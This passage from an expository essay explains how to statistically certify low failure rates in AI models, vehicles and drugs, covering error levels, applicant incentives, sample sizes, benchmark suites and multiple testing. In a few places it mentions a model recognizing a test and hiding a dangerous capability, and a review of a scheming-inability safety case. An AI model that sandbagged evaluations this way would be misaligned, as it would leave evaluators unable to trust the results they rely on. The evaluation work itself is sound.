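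*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) extends the argument to machine learning, using a contest in which models predicted people's life outcomes poorly. If readers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments may pass up more effective policies. If they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may waste public money on algorithms that do not work.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others, for whom errors may have different consequences. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and held that settling on a probability means accepting a claim about the strength of the evidence. In certification, Jeffrey's advice would mean publishing the number of trials and failures so that a hospital and a game studio could each apply their own thresholds.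 That is good practice, but it doesn't help an authority that has to issue a single yes or no. Douglas also considers and rejects the idea of isolating scientists from the consequences of their errors.

Kubiak and colleagues raise a different objection. If the error levels depend on the practical consequences of errors, a test can reach false conclusions more often than true ones, and they argue that no adjustment to the method can fix this. In the second row of the table above, for example, the test certifies only 80 of the 800 safe models and refuses 190 of the 200 unsafe ones. If people read a refusal as "this model is unsafe", only 270 of the 1,000 verdicts are right. A refusal does not mean that, which greatly weakens the objection, but developers, customers and journalists may still read refusals that way.

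Kaur turns the costs into a rule. Let L be the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Deployment is the cheaper choice on average when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/L. If O stands for those odds before the test, Bayes' rule turns this condition into a limit on the error level of a test with known power:

$$\delta \;\le\; \frac{\text{power}}{L \times O}.$$

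Suppose an unsafe deployment costs 100 times as much as a delay and the power is 80%. With even prior odds, δ should be at most 0.8%. If only 20% of submissions are unsafe, 3.2% is low enough, and if 90% are, δ has to be below 0.09%. (This inequality averages over all results that earn a certificate. If the rule tolerates some failures, even the weakest passing result should leave the odds at or below 1/L.)

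Kaur applies the rule to a regulator with the same 100-to-1 losses and even odds, who wants to tell a model with a 1% harm rate from one with 0.5%. A clean run, meaning one with no harmful outputs, then needs to be 100 times less likely from the worse model than from the better one, which takes 915 prompts. It takes 9,204 prompts if both rates are ten times lower, and 92,097 if they are a hundred times lower. A clean run of the required length would provide enough evidence, but even the model with a 0.5% harm rate gets through 915 prompts without a harmful output only about 1% of the time.

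The harm from a failure and the benefit from a successful use also determine the threshold α. If one failure does about 1,000 times as much harm as one successful use does good, use is worthwhile only while R is below about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the natural threshold. The probability of false certification reaches δ at this threshold, but a model there does as much good as harm, so certifying it by mistake does no net harm. The expected net harm is greatest at a slightly higher failure rate. Under the 299-trial rule with α = 1%, the product of excess risk and chance of passing peaks at a failure rate of about 1.3%, where a model passes 1.8% of the time. An authority that knows these harms and benefits should therefore consider the chance of passing over a range of unsafe failure rates, not just δ.

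### Who should choose the numbers

In *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026), Levy and Perl propose dividing the work between a public authority and engineers. They observe that the EU's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST and the Council of Europe's AI convention all call for managing risk, but none gives a number for acceptable risk. The authority would first publicly set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. Engineers would then use a statistical tool called RoMA to compute an upper bound on the model's failure rate, and the model would pass only if that bound did not exceed the authority's limit.

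Levy and Perl compare the acceptable failure probability to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society tolerates in exchange for mobility. Aviation engineers work to a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which also came from expert deliberation and public commitment. Levy and Perl want the chosen probability and its justification to go into the certification record, where the people affected can contest them. They also show how an authority might divide the total allowed failure probability among causes of failure. For an automatic braking system, these could be glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, each weighted by how often the vehicle encounters it. This example is a proof of concept, without results from a deployed system.

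Levy and Perl's proposal rightly has the authority choose the threshold α, because a developer has an obvious interest in a high one. But the authority does not fix the error level δ. (Levy and Perl swap these letters, using δ for the acceptable failure probability and α for the error level.) They treat the confidence level as an input to the engineers' calculation and use 99% in their example. With a threshold of 1%, a developer needs 459 clean trials for 99% confidence, 299 for 95%, and only 161 for 80%. The confidence level matters as much as the threshold because it determines how often unsafe models reach the public, so the authority should fix δ along with the threshold and the input range. Levy and Perl also write that there is always a probability, equal to the error level, that the true failure rate exceeds the certified threshold. This is the same misreading as in *PROSAC*, and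 it could mislead the courts and regulators they are writing for.

### How the error level changes who applies

In practice, the share of unsafe submissions depends on the test, although we have treated it as fixed so far. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) points out that a statistical rule both evaluates the data from an experiment and affects who finds the experiment worth running.

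*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from drug approval. A company pays $10 million for a trial that approves 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million by running the trial, so it doesn't run one, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million, so it runs the trial. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs are then ineffective, although the error level is still 5%.

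An applicant who knows that its product is bad stays away if the expected reward is no more than the cost:

$$\delta \times \text{reward} \le \text{cost}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \le \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{reward}}.$$

Bates and colleagues apply this to simplified versions of the approval rules of the FDA, the US drug regulator, assuming the trials cost $50 million. If the rule requires two successful trials, a placebo has a 0.0625% chance of approval, and submitting one pays off only if approval is worth more than $80 billion. If one trial at a stricter level is enough, the chance is 0.5% and the break-even reward is $10 billion. Under the loosest version, which accepts success in either of two trials, the chance is 4.94% and the break-even reward is about $1 billion, which is less than many drugs earn.

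The applicant's willingness to pay also carries information, and the same four researchers use it to limit the probability that a certificate alone leaves open. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, assume that a company runs a trial only if it expects at least to break even. By its own estimate, then, its chance of approval is at least cost/reward. The chance that the product is ineffective and still gains approval is at most δ. Dividing the second number by the first gives

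$$\Pr(\text{ineffective} \mid \text{approved}) \le \delta \times \frac{\text{reward}}{\text{cost}}.$$

The regulator needs no prior of its own. If the trial costs a tenth of the reward, an error level of δ = 5% guarantees that the probability that an approved model is unsafe is at most 50%. Lowering that limit to 5% requires δ = 0.5%. This probability is based on the applicant's beliefs, which could be wrong. But a similar limit on the expected share of false approvals holds for any group of applicants that does not lose money overall, whatever they believe.

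A very strict error level also does harm, because developers of good products may stay away. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models applicants who know how good their product is and choose how large a trial to pay for. Below a critical error level, no applicant with a worse-than-baseline product finds it profitable to apply. Lowering the level further prevents no more false approvals and can only drive away good products, so the best choice is never below the critical level. The regulator may not notice this loss from the failure rate among good products that apply. In some simulations, relaxing a very strict level raised that rate, because more products only slightly better than the baseline applied.

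Hossain and colleagues estimate that 5% is about right for drugs with typical revenues, but they put the critical level between 10% and 20% for a cancer drug that earns around $5 billion. Bates and colleagues warn against loosening the rules for profitable drugs. Much of the difference comes from which costs they count. Hossain and colleagues include fixed development costs, with a median near $650 million for cancer drugs, while Bates and colleagues count only the $50 million for trials. Which is right depends on when the company decides, because money it has already spent cannot deter it from submitting. An AI developer that seeks a certificate for a finished model has already paid for training, so only the cost of testing, the delay and any penalty for failing count against the reward. If those come to $1 million and the certificate is worth $1 billion, δ would have to be 0.1% or less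 to deter a developer who knows that its model is just above the threshold. A developer whose model is far above the threshold is easier to deter, because the model's chance of passing is well below δ.

An authority can also change the applicant's costs. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) studies a regulator who pays part of the testing costs while capping false approvals. Such a subsidy could help developers of useful but less profitable products to apply. It also makes applying less expensive for a developer who knows its product is bad, so if the authority pays half the applicant's costs, the highest δ that deters this developer falls by half.

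The reward can also be paid in stages as evidence against the null hypothesis accumulates. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) study such contracts in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*. They measure the evidence on a scale where a bad product has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching level a. Suppose entry costs $10 million, and the authority grants market access worth $100 million at level 20 and a further $500 million at level 100. A bad product then earns at most $100 million/20 + $500 million/100 = $10 million on average, which only repays the entry cost, even if the developer can stop the test whenever it likes.

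These incentives work only on developers who know or suspect that their model is unsafe. A developer who wrongly believes that its model is safe will apply anyway, and then only the test can prevent a false certificate.

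## How much data a low failure threshold needs

When an unsafe model does reach the test, the number of trials determines how low a threshold the evaluator can enforce. The 299 trials in the earlier example come from a general formula. The chance of a clean run at the threshold, (1 − α)ⁿ, must be at most δ. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − α) is negative, gives

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)} \;\approx\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha}.$$

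The approximation works because ln(1 − α) is close to −α when α is small. At δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so the evaluator needs about 3/α clean trials. If n trials are all clean, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Threshold α | Clean trials at δ = 5% | at δ = 1% | at δ = 0.1% |
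|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

A threshold ten times lower needs ten times as many trials. Cutting the error level fiftyfold, from 5% to 0.1%, multiplies the trials by only 2.3, but it also makes the test harder for safe models to pass. A model with risk R has a clean run with probability of about e^(−nR), which equals δ^(R/α) for the n above. A model at half the threshold therefore passes with probability √δ, or 22% at δ = 5% and 3% at δ = 0.1%. For a given δ, this probability depends only on the ratio of R to α, so a model at half the test's threshold has the same chance of passing whether the test has 299 trials or 29,956.

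### Allowing some failures

The table shows how much an evaluator gains by running more trials and tolerating a few failures. All four rules use α = 1% and have an error level of at most 5%.

| Rule | Chance of a certificate at R = 1% | at R = 0.5% | at R = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 trials, no failures | 5.0% | 22% | 55% |
| 473 trials, at most 1 | 5.0% | 32% | 76% |
| 1,000 trials, at most 4 | 2.9% | 44% | 95% |
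| 2,000 trials, at most 12 | 3.8% | 79% | over 99.9% |

Going from 299 trials to 1,000 raises the chance of certifying a model that fails 0.2% of the time from 55% to 95% and lowers the chance of false certification. A model that fails 0.5% of the time needs about twice as many trials again to pass reliably. The closer a model's failure rate is to the threshold, the more trials it takes to tell the two apart. Near the threshold, the number of trials grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples it.

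A developer who expects a model's risk to be far below α can choose a small test, while one who expects it to be close to α should plan a large one. The developer has to choose the test size before seeing any results, because extending a 299-trial test to 473 trials after one failure gives an unsafe model a second chance to pass.

### What existing test suites can certify

In July 2026 Kaur audited eight widely used suites of test prompts to see what a run with no failures on each would show. Kaur gives the sizes of five, and the upper bounds and probabilities below follow from those sizes.

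| Suite | Prompts | 95% upper bound after a clean run | Chance of a clean run at a true rate of 1% | at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.01% | 12.2% |

The last column gives the probability of false certification if someone treats a clean run as proof that the failure rate is below 0.1%. With AdvBench, a model that fails at exactly 0.1% would pass 59% of the time. Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, enough for a threshold of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%.

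Kaur assumed the rates of 1% and 0.1% rather than measuring them by running models on the suites. Kaur based them on published estimates, including 8% for frequent kinds of harm and 1% for frontier models, and used the same rates for every suite. The upper bounds do not depend on these assumptions, but what they bound depends on what the suite measures. XSTest's 250 harmless prompts measure how often a model refuses needlessly, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so a perfect score on either does not bound the rate of harmful answers.

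Kaur also distinguishes certifying one model from showing that one model is safer than another. If the true failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, a comparison on AdvBench detects the difference only 22.6% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes 3,679 prompts per model. Comparing that number with 299 overstates how much more data a comparison needs, because the 299-trial rule certifies the model with the 0.5% rate only 22% of the time. At about 80% power, certification takes roughly 2,000 prompts and comparison takes 7,358 in total. Comparison needs more prompts because both models' rates are uncertain, whereas a certification threshold is fixed.

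### Related prompts and adaptive attacks

These sample sizes assume independent trials, but test suites often contain families of prompts built from one template. The survey-research correction described earlier accounts for this by dividing the sample size by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ρ = 0.1, 300 prompts in 30 families of ten count as about 158 independent prompts. A model with a 1% failure rate would then pass all 300 about 20% of the time, compared with 4.9% if the trials were independent.

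Kaur warns that the design effect corrects the variance of an average, and that putting the reduced sample size into the binomial formula gives only a rough answer. A better method is the *beta-binomial* model, in which each family has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. In this example it gives a 12% chance of a clean run. If the model and ρ are right, the evaluator needs 43 families, or 430 prompts, to bring that chance back below 5%. Adding paraphrases to the existing families would help less than adding new families.

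Repeated answers to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response from the published figures, which matters because users receive individual responses. Dependence can also be less obvious. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, judged that tests of a Gemini model's ability to act covertly were less independent than one might expect from their number.

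When an expert attacker sends a hundred probes, choosing each one after reading the previous answer, the whole campaign counts as one trial. The probes share a strategy, so they may all fail together if that strategy is wrong for the model. A second trial means starting again with a different attacker or random seed and carrying nothing over. If five such campaigns all fail, the 95% upper bound on the probability that a campaign succeeds is 45%. That bound is high, but it applies to a whole campaign rather than a single prompt, and a skilled campaign may find a weakness that thousands of fixed prompts would miss.

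Kaur shows how a few campaigns can still be informative. Suppose a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against models known to have a dangerous capability. If the model under test has it too, two independent campaigns both fail only 1% of the time. The evaluator has to measure the 90% on a reference model and assume the campaign would work equally well on the new one. That assumption fails if the new model recognizes the test and hides the capability. The strength of the evidence also depends on the campaign's success rate against safe models. If that rate is 85%, a failed campaign is only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one.

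### From one attempt to many

A low risk per attempt can add up to a high risk over many attempts. If each attempt fails independently with probability R, the probability of at least one failure in N attempts is 1 − (1 − R)ᴺ. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 uses. To keep the probability of any failure below ε, R has to be below about ε/N, and showing this at δ = 5% takes about 3N/ε trials with no failures. Showing that the chance of any failure in a million uses is below 1% would take about 300 million such trials.

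Much smaller tests can be enough when a harm requires an agent to complete several difficult steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks with milestones that an agent must pass in order. The evaluator starts the agent from a prepared state just before each milestone and records whether it gets past. The paper's example uses results from Phuong and colleagues (2024), in which two early Gemini models each failed all ten unguided trials at each of four milestones.

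The question is how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. An attempt here means one try at one milestone. With δ = 2.5%, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Let p₁ to p₄ be the agent's success probabilities at the four milestones. The forty trials all fail with probability (1 − p₁)¹⁰ × … × (1 − p₄)¹⁰. The evaluator rules out every combination for which this is below 2.5%.
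2. Among the remaining combinations, the product of the four probabilities is largest when they are equal, at p = 1 − 0.025^(1/40) = 8.8%.
3. If a failure erases all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row. Each possible run of four has probability at most p⁴, about 0.006%, and in B attempts such a run can end in B − 3 places. The chance of completion is therefore at most (B − 3)p⁴, which stays below 1% up to 169 attempts.
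4. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total. The worst-case chance is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the same forty trials certify only ten attempts.

A computer-assisted calculation raises the 169 to 185. The difference grows with the number of attempts. For a million attempts and a completion probability of at most 0.01%, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' method needs about 1,200 clean trials if failures erase all progress, and about 16 million if they erase none. Before relying on such a certificate, the evaluator should find out how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. An agent that can save files or leave notes for its next attempt may keep more progress than the evaluator intended.

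The small number of trials also depends on multiplying the four probabilities. Ten trials without a success at a single milestone show only that its success probability is below about 31%. Multiplying requires that an agent's chance at each milestone stays below the tested value whatever has happened before. A shared cause can violate this requirement. For example, if some hidden circumstance makes every step succeed in 10% of campaigns, two steps succeed together 10% of the time, not the 1% that multiplying would give. The forty trials do not test this requirement or the method's other assumptions, which are that the agent cannot skip milestones or take another route, and that the prepared states are no harder than those the agent would reach by itself.

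### One failure in a billion hours

Software engineers faced the same limits decades ago. In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued that testing could not feasibly establish the failure rates that life-critical software requires, and Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. By the rule of three, supporting a limit of one failure per billion hours takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that after a system has run for some time without failing, an assessor with no other evidence should give it only about even odds of running that long again without failing.

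*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does the calculation for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. If the fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, showing that it is lower takes 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of success and 11 billion for an 80% chance. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 518 years to cover 11 billion miles.

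*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes such estimates for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275-million-mile figure is unaffected because it comes from the binomial formula. The 11-billion-mile figure does rely on a normal distribution, but the effect is modest because that many miles would include about 100 deaths. A proper test of the null hypothesis would use the standard error at the human rate, which raises the figure to about 13 billion miles.

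Actual fleets have now reached the lower end of this range. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from "more than 220 million" through March (Waymo, 2026). Even if no one had died in those miles, the 95% upper bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the 2013 American average. Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes. At its pace from April through June, reaching 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

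More common outcomes need far fewer miles. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, against about 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. If the crashes were independent events under fixed conditions, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate would be about 0.03 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human rate of 0.21.

But Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software. Waymo pools them because separating them by version would reduce statistical power. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says the constant changes make firm conclusions difficult. A certificate for the current version could count only the miles that version has driven, unless the evaluator assumes updates never make the car less safe.

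Rare situations can also go nearly untested even when the average is good. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure, among other incidents. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, and a situation that makes up 0.1% of that driving would account for only about 271,000 miles.

### Ways to need less data

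Each method for certifying very low failure rates with fewer trials replaces some of the missing data with an assumption. In *importance sampling*, the evaluator tests risky cases more often than they occur in use, then gives each a lower weight in the average. If case x occurs in use with probability P(x) and the evaluator tests it with probability Q(x), weighting each loss by P(x)/Q(x) makes the expected value of the average equal to the true risk, provided that Q(x) is above zero for every case in which the model can fail.

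Suppose that all of a model's failures come from requests about chemistry, which make up 1% of use. An overall threshold of 0.01% then corresponds to 1% among chemistry requests, so 299 trials without a failure are enough, instead of 29,956. If chemistry is really 3% of use, the same trials support a threshold of only 0.03%. And if the model can also fail on other topics, the 299 trials don't bound the rate of those failures. Checking the other 99% of requests for a failure rate near 0.01% takes tens of thousands of trials again. Importance sampling therefore works well for estimating a known kind of failure, but much less well for ruling out unknown ones.

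*Multilevel splitting* divides a rare event into a sequence of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. The milestone method above is an example. Its intermediate states must represent those the system would pass through, and it does not count failures that happen by another route.

*Tail extrapolation* uses a continuous score, such as the model's confidence in a wrong answer. The evaluator fits a curve to the observed scores and uses it to estimate the probability of a score high enough to count as a failure, even if no score in the sample came close. If scores follow a normal distribution and failure begins six standard deviations above the mean, the estimated failure rate is about one in a billion. But suppose one input in 100,000 also triggers an unrelated fault. A sample of 1,000 contains no such input 99% of the time, so the scores look normal and the estimate is too low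 by a factor of 10,000. Statistical checks mostly test how well the curve fits the observed scores, so they provide little evidence about its shape beyond that range, which determines the estimate.

RoMA, the tool Levy and Perl propose for regulators, relies on this kind of extrapolation. It takes one input, such as a photograph, and makes many slightly altered copies by adding random noise up to a fixed limit. For each copy, it records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores look normally distributed, transforms them if they do not, and uses the normal curve to calculate how often the confidence would cross a chosen threshold. An extended version, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one category, averages the results and adds an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

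Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact calculations on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and took under 16 minutes where the exact method took hours. For language models given text with random typing errors, the scores often failed the normality check even after transformation, but RoMA's estimates were still close. For example, it estimated 94.44% robustness when the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small for a failure rate of about 5%, but it is 1.7 million times the one-in-a-billion limit in their braking example. These comparisons therefore do not show that the method works at such low rates.

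When the normality check fails, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of alterations until the scores pass, or testing every possible alteration. With a narrower range, the certificate covers fewer conditions, and passing the check still does not prove that the extreme scores follow the normal curve. Testing every alteration avoids the assumption of normality but quickly becomes impractical.

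gRoMA's error margin raises a separate difficulty. Levy and Perl note that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the sample size in advance for a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence. They do not give the number. With the usual form of the inequality it is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if every estimated failure rate is zero. The exact formula for clean trials would reduce this to 4.6 billion. The tool also starts only from images that the model classifies correctly, so its result leaves out pedestrians whom the model misses without any added noise. Finally, the aviation limit is a rate per hour, while gRoMA estimates a probability per altered image. A braking system may process many images each second, so its limit per image might have to be much lower still.

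## Testing many settings, attacks and model versions

The sample sizes above are for a single test of one fixed model, but evaluators usually have to run many tests. A developer may choose among twenty cutoffs for a safety filter, an attacker may have hundreds of ways to configure an attack, and a new version of the model may come out every week. How to combine the results depends on who chooses the setting once the model is in use. The model has to be safe at every setting if attackers or users choose it, but one safe setting is enough if the developer chooses it and can tell which one is safe.

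### When every test must pass

If a certificate must cover N settings with risks R₁ to R_N, the null hypothesis is that at least one of these risks is at or above α. The evaluator computes a valid p-value for each setting and certifies the model only if the largest p-value is at or below δ.

The largest p-value is itself valid for this null. If the null is true, some setting j is unsafe. The largest p-value cannot be u or less unless p_j is too, so

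$$\Pr\big(\max_i p_i \le u\big) \;\le\; \Pr(p_j \le u) \;\le\; u.$$

The last step follows from the validity of p_j. The proof does not require independent p-values, so the evaluator can run the same prompts at every setting. Statisticians call this kind of all-or-none test an *intersection-union test*, and *Familial inference* (2022) credits it to a 1982 paper by Berger. Software companies can apply the same logic by releasing a new feature only if it is not much worse on any of several measures. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) confirms that such decisions need no correction for the number of tests.

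With 20 settings, α = 1% and δ = 5%, the evaluator therefore needs 299 clean trials at each setting, the same number as for a single test. However, requiring the model to pass at every setting reduces power. A model that fails 0.1% of the time at every setting passes one test 74% of the time, but passes all 20 only 0.25% of the time if each test uses separate prompts. Larger tests that allow a few failures largely solve this problem. With 1,000 trials per setting and at most 4 failures in each, the same model passes all 20 tests 93% of the time.

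Each test must stay at the 5% level, even when a model has to pass every test to be certified. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) notes that if two independent tests each have error level α and both nulls are true, the chance of rejecting both is only α², or 0.25% for α = 5%. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, mentions a proposal to regain power by loosening the level of each test. This would be a mistake for a safety certificate. If all 20 settings were exactly at the threshold and the tests were independent, a level of 86% per test would keep the overall error at 5%. But a model with one setting at the threshold and 19 perfect ones would pass up to 86% of the time, and the 5% cap has to hold for that model too.

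### When one pass is enough

Now suppose the developer will deploy whichever of the 20 settings passes. If all 20 are exactly at the threshold and the evaluator tests each on separate cases at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This chance of at least one false certification among a set of tests is called the *family-wise error rate*.

The *Bonferroni correction* brings the probability that any unsafe setting passes back to at most δ by testing each of the N settings at the level δ/N. That probability is at most the sum of the unsafe settings' separate probabilities of passing. There are at most N of these, each no more than δ/N, so their sum is at most δ. For 20 settings, the level is 0.25%, and each setting needs 597 clean trials instead of 299. The number of trials per setting grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of N, so 1,001 settings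 need 986 clean trials each.

Developers who skip the correction often choose the setting with the lowest observed failure rate. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, explain that such a setting may look best only by chance. Suppose 20 settings all have a true failure rate of 1.5%, and each gets 300 separate trials. There is a 71% chance that at least one setting fails no more than once, which is an observed rate of 0.33% or less.

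Learn then Test, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, avoids this problem in five steps:

1. The developer lists the candidate settings before seeing the calibration data.
2. The evaluator gives each setting its own null hypothesis, that the risk at that setting is too high.
3. The evaluator runs every setting on the calibration data and computes a valid p-value for each.
4. A correction such as Bonferroni selects the settings with low enough p-values, keeping the family-wise error rate at or below δ.
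5. The developer deploys any of the selected settings, or none if the list is empty.

The fifth step lets the developer choose any setting on the list because, with probability at least 1 − δ, all of them are safe. The developer can even reuse the same data to pick the most useful one. Farzaneh and Simeone also discuss a weaker guarantee, which limits the expected share of unsafe settings on the list. Using it allows more settings to be selected, but it no longer ensures that the developer's choice is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. If one selected setting in twenty is unsafe, it may well be the most permissive one, which the developer is most likely to want.

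A setting may also have to meet several limits at once, such as one on harmful answers and another on needless refusals. The evaluator takes the largest p-value within each setting and applies the correction across settings. Angelopoulos and colleagues used this method to calibrate an object detector on 3,000 images, with three limits and 6,250 combinations of settings.

### Testing settings in a fixed order

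A developer often knows in advance which settings are likely to be safest, and *fixed-sequence testing* uses this knowledge. The evaluator tests the settings in an order chosen beforehand, each at the full level δ, and stops at the first one that does not pass. The table shows the first 5 of 20 filter cutoffs, from strictest to loosest, with invented results from 1,000 prompts.

| Cutoff | Failures | p-value | Bonferroni (level 0.25%) | Fixed sequence (level 5%) |
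|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00004 | certify | certify |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0005 | certify | certify |
| 3 | 3 | 0.010 | refuse | certify |
| 4 | 4 | 0.029 | refuse | certify |
| 5 | 7 | 0.22 | refuse | refuse and stop |

Twenty tests at 5% each can have a combined error of only 5%. The position of the first unsafe setting in the order depends on the true risks, not on the data, and the chance that this setting passes its test is at most δ. If it fails, the procedure ends before testing any later unsafe setting, so the evaluator certifies no unsafe setting.

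However, one early failure ends the procedure, no matter how good the later settings are. A poor order therefore reduces the test's power, but the guarantee still holds. If the best order is unclear, the evaluator can start at several points and divide δ among them, or use part of the data to learn an order and the rest to test the settings in that order. More generally, the evaluator can give each setting a share of δ and, once a setting is certified, reassign its share to other settings.

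Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the methods on a program that labels the objects in photographs, with 1,001 possible cutoffs and 4,000 calibration images. With a limit of 50% on false labels, fixed-sequence testing gave a median of six labels per image and Bonferroni gave five. The small difference is plausible with this much data, because the amount of data the Bonferroni correction requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of cutoffs. Fixed-sequence testing is more valuable when calibration cases are scarce.

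### When an attacker chooses the setting

*PROSAC*, the method for certifying image classifiers, covers the opposite case, in which an attacker chooses the setting. The attacker makes small changes to an image to make the model misclassify it. A *budget* limits the size of the changes, and settings such as the number of steps and the step size control how the attack searches for them. The risk at each setting is the share of images that the model classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The null hypothesis is that the highest risk over all settings is above α.

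Feng and colleagues call a model *(α, ζ)-safe* if the probability of falsely certifying it is at most the error level ζ. Read literally, this definition describes the test rather than the model, because a valid test meets the condition for every model. In practice, they use the term for a model that passes the test. They calculate a p-value for each attack setting with the Hoeffding–Bentkus formula and use the largest, for the reason given above.

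Computing each p-value means attacking every calibration image, so checking hundreds of settings is slow. PROSAC instead searches for the largest p-value by *Bayesian optimisation*. After each round, it fits a statistical model to the p-values found so far and uses it to predict the p-value at every other setting, with an uncertainty for each prediction. It then tries the setting where the prediction plus an allowance for uncertainty is highest. After the last round, it returns the average of the p-values from all rounds.

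An average cannot exceed the largest value, so this output tends to be too low. Feng and colleagues compensate by requiring it to fall below a stricter threshold, ζ′, which is ζ minus both a bound on the search error and the probability that this bound fails. The bound shrinks with more rounds if the p-values vary smoothly from one setting to the next. The theorem shows that some stricter threshold works after enough rounds, but the formula for the bound leaves constants unspecified, so an evaluator can't use it to calculate ζ′.

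Feng and colleagues presented the method at the AAAI conference in 2025. They tested nine image models on 1,000 images from the ImageNet collection. Three of the models were ResNets, an older design that builds up an image from local features, and three were vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. The other three were trained specifically to resist attacks. With their choice of α = 10% and ζ = 5%, the Hoeffding–Bentkus formula certifies a model if no setting fools it on more than 80 of the 1,000 images, while the exact binomial test would allow 84.

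The p-values rose as the attack budget grew. Larger models had lower p-values in both families, and the vision transformers did better than the ResNets. Special training generally helped, but those models were less accurate on ordinary images. Attacks with access to a model's internals were more effective, even with smaller budgets. These comparisons are informative but not certified. A lower p-value on the same 1,000 images means fewer observed failures at the worst setting found, but the test does not check whether the difference between two models could be due to chance.

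The certificate's reliability also depends on whether the search finds the unsafe settings. Suppose an attack has 100 settings, of which 99 fool the model on 2% of images and one, the unsafe setting, fools it on 30%. A search that tries 30 settings at random misses the unsafe one 70% of the time, and the model then almost certainly passes. Testing on more images does not reduce the chance of missing it. Bayesian optimisation does better than random search when nearby settings give similar results, but those results do not help it find an isolated unsafe setting. If the evaluator uses the largest p-value found, the probability of false certification is at most δ plus the probability that the search misses every unsafe setting.

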